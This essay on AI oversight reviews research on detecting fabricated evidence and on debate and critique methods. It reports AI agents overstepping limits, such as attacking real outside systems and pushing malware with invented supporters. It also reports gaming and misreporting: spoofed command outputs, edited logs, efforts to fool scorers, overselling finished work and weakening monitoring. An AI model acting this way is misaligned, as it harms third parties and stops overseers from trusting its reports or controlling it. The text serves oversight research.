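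Receipts caused the most false alarms. Participants rejected 51% of the real ones, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper. An overseer who isn't used to raw logs could similarly mistake an honest agent's crashes and duplicate entries for signs of fabrication.

The AI models, by contrast, never rejected a real photograph but missed more than half of the fakes. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together, while all four models confidently called it real. One of them cited the natural lighting and textures.

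All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that this overlap would have been about 10% if the models had made their mistakes independently. Much of the difference arises because some generators' fakes are harder for every model to detect. If the models' mistakes had been independent within each generator, the overlap would still have been about 29%. The remaining ten percentage points suggest that the models share some blind spots. Whatever the cause, a second opinion from another model would not have helped much with the best fakes.

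Participants judged each item on its own, without a case file, witness statement or delivery record, and they couldn't zoom in. A court would usually have more to compare, though a dishonest claimant could fabricate some of that too.

### Evidence written to support a false claim

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, studied written evidence. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims and draft three pieces of supporting evidence for each. The model then criticised each draft's authenticity and rewrote it to address the criticism, for up to five rounds. For the claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America, the first draft of the evidence was a social media comment from someone surprised by the news. After three rounds, it was an account of interviews with astronomers on Chile's national broadcaster.

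Two specialists in misinformation rated the credibility of 200 pieces of this evidence from 1 to 5, without looking anything up. The average was 3.79, and 89.5% of the pieces scored 3 or more, which counted as credible. In a separate test, two specialists rated how strongly 200 pieces supported their claims. The average was 3.68, and 90% scored 3 or more. Wan and colleagues conclude that although the truth of the evidence is hard to assess, people can still see its persuasive intent.

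But the second test measured only how strongly the evidence supported the claim, not what the writer intended or whether the claim was false. A genuine interview with astronomers would also support the claim it accompanied, as would most of what an honest agent puts in its folder. If 90% of genuine evidence visibly supports its claim too, seeing that support has a likelihood ratio of 1. In the 500-trial safety test, for example, the overseer can see at once that the log is meant to show that the model passed, whether the log is real or invented.

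Recognising the purpose of a piece of evidence can still help an overseer decide what to check. Someone who sees that the case for the eclipse story rests on a broadcast can ask the broadcaster whether it aired the interviews. The specialists had no chance to do this. They also saw only fabricated evidence, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rated genuine evidence higher.

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy with a similar weakness. An AI model reads the evidence first and adds a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true. These warnings reduced other models' belief in the false claims by 8% to 41% on average. Since every claim in the test was false, the test doesn't show how much the warnings would reduce belief in true ones.

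The rewriting had a large effect on AI readers. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest false claims was 1.94 without evidence. The first drafts lowered it to 1.72, perhaps because they were crude, but the third-round evidence raised it to 3.91. Reasoning before answering did not protect the models. Qwen-turbo's average was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without it. An agent that could test its folder on a copy of the AI reviewer might improve its fabrications in the same way.

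The evidence came in sets of three, but each piece was rewritten separately and did not have to agree with the others on any details, so this was hardly a test of linked evidence.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in both of those studies could use only the material they were given, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, let participants do research online. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them also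 received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. At 20 minutes a question, each participant did about 16 hours of research without beating that score.

In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues then looked at how participants' confidence had changed. Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

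Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so a careful researcher would become more confident in some wrong answers. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should go up to 80% after finding nothing and down to 33% after finding a contradiction. Their average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to 66%, whereas the participants' average rose.

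Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but some participants may have given up and deferred to the model. One wrote that, on a legal question, there was "no choice but to lean towards" the AI's answer, because it was usually right. The lists of research questions didn't help much either. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

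The participants consulted websites that GPT-4 did not control, so their research was an external check. The check failed partly because they knew too little about law or surgery to interpret what they found. An overseer needs much less expertise to check a bill for machine time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, also reports an experiment in which 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, about four problems each. They got 71% of the answers right, compared with 75% for the model alone. Each person faced one problem on which the model's direct answer had been wrong, and 72 of the 192 solved it anyway. In 40 of those 72 cases, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

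Contradictions were thus a useful clue, but GPT-3.5 wasn't trying to maintain a false story.

### A second look at an encouraging result

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. This seemed to show that people could get reliable work out of an AI that knew more than they did. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the attempts at factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best.

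Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. The chatbot has a 60% chance of being right on any question. If the person relies on the chatbot only for the questions they don't know, they score 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%. This is higher than either score alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the chatbot's work. The advantage disappears once the chatbot correctly answers every question the person knows.

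The length of the conversations doesn't prove that people did this, because hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. They could not have known those answers beforehand, so some of the original benefit may have come from questioning the chatbot well.

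### Two older studies

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

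Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65% afterwards. For incorrect programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18 percentage points. The reading model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model produced incorrect code that passed the simple tests the students wrote.

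The programming result is slightly indirect because Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings for that task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in a larger set. This imitated the students, who checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The model therefore learned to pass the checks its judges were likely to use, without being told to mislead them.

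In all these experiments, people judged single answers or programs under tight time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so few people could have read one in three minutes. More time might have helped, but in the later GPT-4 study, people with 20 minutes for research did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current systems, so we can infer little from the exact figures about how convincing a current model's mistakes would be.

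In the other study, from 2023, the eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare asked GPT-4 to invent clinical data showing that one type of corneal transplant worked better than another. It produced records for hundreds of patients. The journal *Nature* asked two specialists, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine them. The specialists noticed that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Measurements from before and after surgery were also uncorrelated, although in real patients they usually are correlated.

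A careful forger could have removed these clues, as with the fabricated psychology data. The specialists also had only one dataset to examine. Forging data that had to match a hospital's appointment book or surgical records would have been much harder.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system that writes research papers, reports a case with fewer visible clues. When a reviewer asked for an extra comparison, the system tended to invent the results. Reviewers could not reliably detect this from the paper. A person had to compare the reported results with the original files, which worked only because the system had not invented files to match.

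### Why convincing results are now weaker evidence

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues in general terms that AI makes scientific results harder to trust. Few spurious results used to be convincing, because it was hard to make them so. Generative AI makes many more of them convincing. Most genuine results already looked convincing, so the proportion that do can't rise as much, and the likelihood ratio of a convincing result falls.

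The main example is research that uses AI to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from a scan of their brain. An image generator can produce a sharp, realistic picture even if the scan shows only that the person is looking at some kind of animal. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so that a realistic picture has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be used to identify the right picture among 100 similar ones. If genuine reconstructions pass this test 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of 90.

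Trying many analyses and reporting only the best one also weakens the evidence. Suppose 90% of genuine results look convincing but only 2% of spurious ones do, so a genuine result is 45 times as likely to look convincing. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one spurious result looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. An AI agent can run 20 analyses in minutes, and the folder may contain only one of them.

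Kamitani and Shirakawa also point out that improving a presentation can't add information about what happened. A clearer plot of the 500 trials may help the overseer read the log, but it isn't further evidence that the trials took place.

They recommend negative controls, which means running the whole procedure on cases known to lack the effect and counting how often the result still looks convincing. In the safety test, a company could disable the program that runs the trials, ask the agent for the usual report and see whether reviewers accept it.

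Kamitani and Shirakawa present an argument, not an experiment. They chose most of the percentages for illustration, and they acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. They also note that a more demanding test may reject some genuine results.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can detect fabricated evidence that a capable AI has made consistent across several channels to deceive them. There is also little direct evidence on whether the methods meant to help overseers work. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which a scalable oversight method helped human judges do better than they did by reading a leading model's chosen answer and its argument for it.

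Alfaqeeh and colleagues' comparison of AI-written papers with their result files is probably the closest study of linked evidence. The agents had no evident plan to make the files support false numbers, but checking was still difficult. An AI verifier traced more of the valid numbers than the researchers' fixed program did, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers that came from the wrong source. Of the numbers the fixed program couldn't certify, human labellers traced 57% to a proper source in one sample and 72% in another, so a failed check was poor evidence that a number was false.

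Researchers could base a direct experiment on the safety test. They would prepare many folders that all report a pass, and would need to know for each one whether the trials took place and whether the model deserved to pass.

| | The model should pass | The model should fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent ran the trials** | Accurate report | Honest error, such as testing the wrong version |
| **The agent invented the log** | Fabricated evidence for a true claim | Fabricated evidence for a false claim |

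With all four kinds of folder, the researchers could tell whether people were detecting fabrication or just false conclusions. They would use the honest folders to measure how often people raised false alarms, so they would have to leave in the crashes, duplicate entries and small mistakes.

The fabricating agent would need a fair chance to succeed. It should be able to run the same consistency checks as the overseers and revise its folder after criticism from an AI reviewer, as GPT-4.1 did with the false news evidence. The researchers should also use several AI systems as fabricators. Otherwise, the overseers might learn to recognise one system's patterns and seem better at detecting fabrication than they are.

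The overseers should be people who review this kind of work professionally, and they should have hours to examine each folder. One group could receive only the folder, a second could also use an AI helper, and a third could also see records the agent cannot alter, such as the cloud provider's bill. A fourth could use a limited budget to repeat trials on a separate machine. The researchers would record which checks people chose and how they interpreted the results, then compare each group with a policy of approving everything.

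The experiment would show how close current systems come to perfectly imitating honest folders, and whether people use outside records well when they have them.

These experiments would be expensive. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 93 judgments of fabricated folders in each group. If each folder takes two hours to review, each group needs about 1,900 hours of work when one folder in ten is fabricated, and about 19,000 hours when one in a hundred is. A high rate of fabrication would save money, but it would probably make reviewers more alert than they would be at work. Researchers could compare the methods at a high rate first, then test the best one in a smaller trial where fabrications are rare.

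## What AI agents have fabricated in tests and in use

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but AI agents have already produced false evidence without being asked to. The best-documented cases come from two security tests in July 2026, and a study of ordinary coding work gives some idea of how common milder cases are.

### Invented supporters

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks.

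AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

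In the worst case, which AISI (2026) examined again in October, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, where one of the project's maintainers had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, submitted its code and created several fake people to urge one of the maintainers to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its reply to the maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair."

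The maintainer refused the change anyway. The agent could invent any number of supporters, but it had to show the maintainer the code, and the attack could work only if that code contained something harmful. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code on an isolated system. An invented log of 500 trials is harder to catch this way because it only has to look right.

AISI discovered the attack separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, found the proposed change on GitHub, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent had tidied up what the public could see, but AISI still had its own record of the agent's actions.

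The response to the alert was quick, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, and that monitoring was not designed to watch the test. Staff had to review all 122 runs to establish how many were affected. AISI is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

It is unclear whether the agent thought it was deceiving a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

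These results show the risk of relying on an agent's written reasoning. Someone who read in that reasoning that the maintainer was simulated might have excused the attack as part of a game. The agent writes both its reasoning and its summary, so an overseer has to check both against what the agent did.

The conditions of the test probably encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

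### Altered records in the Hugging Face break-in

Earlier in July, OpenAI agents in a different hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

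In the ExploitGym test, an agent must obtain a flag by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in software they shared. About 1,200 agents came to use it as a message board. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

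But they didn't think a correct flag would be enough. They concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way, so they wanted false evidence of how they had obtained it. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board went into finding ways to fool or tamper with the scoring. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

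OpenAI's scoring did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have just submitted the flags they had calculated. Unlike British intelligence in the war, they could not see how their target judged the evidence, and they wrongly guessed that the scoring would check the transcripts.

The agents did falsify some records. In at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%, the output shown for a command was not what that command would have produced. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". They found no case in which an agent had used the method to fake an entire successful result, but many agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably before they could submit their work.

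Agents also edited or deleted logs they could reach, though they usually realised the scorer was unlikely to use them. One wrote that such a log was "not source of truth". Another considered writing an entire false log and reasoned that "our fake could be detailed enough".

OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a separate mechanism, and the investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry. To fake a command's output, an agent first had to take steps that appeared in its transcript. Agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. A transcript could therefore contain both a false output and the agent's plan to produce it.

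Some of the false evidence targeted other agents. These agents encountered forged messages and impersonation on their own board and eventually devised a digital signature system to establish who had written each message.

### Deceiving a scorer and deceiving a person

Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, the agent's aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. A search for reasoning about avoiding detection by people found only rare and weak examples. In one of the clearest, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary diagnostics.

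This could mean that the agents were reluctant to deceive people, or that they had little reason to, since they believed a program would decide whether they passed. In AISI's test, the agent had to win over a person to get what it wanted, and it invented several other people to do so. In the 500-trial safety test, an agent that wanted a pass would have the same reason to deceive the overseer as the Hugging Face agents had to deceive the scorer.

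The altered outputs were also harder to find than the crude examples suggest. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but these covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. Their first scan for deception missed the false outputs. The investigators learned of these outputs on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts, and then ran a new scan specifically for tampering.

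Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material, using about $400,000 of computing credit. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying but are not confident they would have. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could redact confidential information, though they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

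Many of the other agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

The first sign of trouble had been an outage on 4 July, before the main incident, caused by agents' heavy use of the shared software. OpenAI's security staff began to investigate. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. Agents in the new test had set up another message board by 8 July. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July.

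### False claims in everyday work

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for analysing agents' behaviour. About 5,000 of the sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

An AI judge looked for two kinds of behaviour. "Overselling" meant that the agent made its work seem more complete or better checked than the transcript supported. "Monitor evasion" meant that the agent weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission. The judge counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

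| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, the rate of severe overselling was about 1.1%. An overseer who accepts 40 pieces of work a month would have a 52% chance of receiving at least one severe case at the SWE-chat rate, but a 4% chance at the Transluce rate.

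In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of software tests. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then wrote a summary that said the tests were converted, with a tick beside the claim. Its reasoning just before the summary mentioned the deleted test. A user who read only the summary would have been misled, but the judge could compare it with the rest of the transcript.

In other severe cases, agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. The favourable review in the safety test could be false in the same way. The overseer could find out in a minute by getting the review directly from the second AI's records.

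An agent could oversell its results in a research report in the same way. For example, it might try to invent a better method for training AI models and describe a small improvement as a breakthrough. Someone who read only the report would overestimate the method, but comparing its improvement with an established method's would correct this.

### The cases nobody has found

In a post for METR, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems "still seem relatively bad" at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning, logs and other automatic records. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for another two and a half hours.

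This judgement is about reviewers who could see much more than a finished report. In the laboratory studies, human judges usually saw only an answer, a program or a picture. An overseer who receives a folder that the agent has prepared is more like those judges than like an investigator with 1,300 raw transcripts.

The judgement also depends on incidents that people discovered because some evidence survived, so it leaves out any agent that left no trace. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A longer list shows that misconduct is widespread, but not what share of it people catch.

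Some of the evidence is less affected by this bias. AISI reviewed every run of its test, including those that had raised no alarm. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation came from a search for agents that had used the message board, whether or not anyone suspected them of falsifying records. Zhang scored ordinary sessions as well as suspicious ones. But all three reviews relied on what the records contained. If an agent had falsified its transcript well enough to match its summary, the AI judge would have counted the session as honest.

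Finding no subtle fakes is weak evidence that none exist unless the search was likely to catch them. Suppose the Hugging Face transcripts contained five. A search with a 50% chance of catching each one would miss all five 3% of the time, but a search with a 10% chance would miss them all 59% of the time. Wijk and colleagues doubt that their scans would have caught more sophisticated attempts to hide evidence. Investigators could measure a search's detection rate by planting altered transcripts among the real ones and counting how many it finds.

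Reviewers may also lose some of their present advantages. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Rein warns that agents could start to cover up their misbehaviour, and that records help only if the agent can't tamper with them, so companies should protect their recording systems as carefully as other critical security systems. If companies report fewer incidents next year, that could mean either that agents are behaving better or that they have become better at hiding what they do.

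## What this means when AI systems help check AI systems

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and an overseer with 500 long trials to review would need similar help. Several proposed methods organise this help so that a person can trust the result. They can reveal mistakes in reasoning that the person would have missed, but they all need some true evidence to start from.

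### Critique, decomposition and debate

The simplest method is critique, in which one AI does the work, another lists possible flaws, and a person decides which are real. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI's critiques. In the safety test, a critic might point out that trial 212 timed out and that the agent counted it as a pass. The overseer can then check the record of that trial. Critique therefore assumes that a person can recognise a real flaw once the critic has pointed it out.

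Recursive decomposition splits a question that is too big for a person into smaller ones and gives each to a helper, which may split it again. "Did the model pass?" might become "Does the code measure the right thing?" and "Does the log show only two failures?". The log question then splits into 500 more, such as "Did the monitor stay on throughout trial 212?". In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, these last questions are the leaves of a tree, and a human must be able to judge them. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes the hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to a point where a person fully understood why it was correct.

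A person who had to judge all 500 leaves would save no time. Debate is a way to reach the one leaf that matters. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, it works like this:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other one.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
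4. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each system to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two debaters disagree about how many failures the log contains. Alice claims two and Bob claims three. Alice has to say how many failures are in trials 1 to 250 and how many are in trials 251 to 500. Bob picks the half where Alice's count is wrong, and Alice splits that half again. After at most nine splits they disagree about a single trial, and the person reads that one record. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes below a very large number.

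The person now knows what the record of that trial shows, but not whether anyone ran the trial. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit, writing that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie", and that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. Their experiment met this condition. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a simple program that had to name the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, whereas an agent that writes its own log can put anything in it.

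*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a better ending. One AI submits a large change to a company's software, and another claims that one function in it returns a wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the live system uses. A person can look that up quickly without understanding the rest of the code. The answer is reliable because the live system is an external check. If the person instead read the version number in a file the first AI had written, the debate would narrow the question without settling it.

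### Eight helpers reading one log

Suppose the overseer asks eight AI helpers to look for signs that the agent invented the log, and each has a 30% chance of noticing. If the chances are independent, the chance that all eight miss the fabrication is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 94%. If they all read the same consistent log and either all notice or all miss the fabrication for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%. If the log contains no sign of fabrication, the chance is zero however many helpers read it.

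Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Say that half of all invented logs contain a clue that each helper notices 60% of the time, and the other half contain none. Each helper still catches 30% of the invented logs. Eight helpers would catch nearly all the logs with a clue and none of the others, or about 50% in total. Eight hundred helpers would do no better. A company that has measured only one helper's success rate therefore doesn't know how much a team would add.

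More helpers also raise more false alarms. If each of the eight independently flags 5% of honest folders, 34% of honest folders will be flagged by at least one helper. If one folder in every hundred is fabricated, the overseer would investigate about 33 honest folders to catch it.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because those models were also more accurate. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example,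 a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This implies that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, instead of the roughly 8% expected if their errors were independent.

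A standard formula converts such overlaps into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and provided as much as 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number of judges measures information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

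Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models that judged how the two sentences in a pair were related. Together, the models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, so the models' answers to some of the 51 may have been reasonable.

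Having several models vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote rejected a correct answer.

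The evidence is mixed on whether using a reviewer from another company helps an overseer avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in mistakes between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. Using a weaker model may help more. The small open models shared few mistakes with the leading ones, and adding five of them to six leading models doubled the equivalent number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models (91.5% versus 93.3%).

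These were ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. An agent that tests its folder on one leading model before submitting it could probably do better than chance at fooling the others.

### Is it harder to lie than to expose a lie?

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The argument is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

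Debate often failed in trials that OpenAI ran with human debaters in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Both debaters understood a physics problem that the judge found confusing, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One argued honestly and the other defended a wrong answer. Judges were supposed to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from weak points. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

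The researchers then made the debaters narrow the argument to one claim at a time, and dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. In the safety test, a debater might claim that the monitor "stayed on", then explain later that a brief pause doesn't count. Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The researchers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of anything said since. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. Cross-examination applies the idea of separated provers and has the same limits.

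Barnes and colleagues also had trouble with a question about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but the debaters couldn't explain why. The researchers decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater could only say that there was empirical evidence. Debaters would have the same problem arguing about whether an agent ran 500 trials last Tuesday.

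In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a harder problem, which it called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither side knows where it is. The simplest example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below a certain value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which without, in effect, finding the factors.

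Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, a person who checks a random step has a 99% chance of finding it sound. In a valid argument the chance is 100%, so finding one sound step gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 in favour of the argument being valid. The person would have to check 95 of the 100 steps and find them all sound to reach a ratio of 20. The person also can't simply trust a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a valid argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct flawed arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied.

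An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that enough work will find, whereas an invented log may contain no mistakes. If Bob knows that the agent never ran the trials, he can't prove it from the folder, but he can tell the judge to look at the cloud provider's bill. Debate may help most with fabricated evidence by giving the debater who wants to expose the lie a reason to find the most revealing external check. This works only if the judge is able and willing to make that check.

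### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The two sides now have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
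4. They repeat the process with that claim until a person can judge what is left.

Alice earns a reward only if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of his error. For the flawed 100-step argument, Bob can now say that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. To win, Alice has to find a step where his estimate is badly wrong. Neither side knows where the mistake is, so Alice will probably pick a sound step, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computation.

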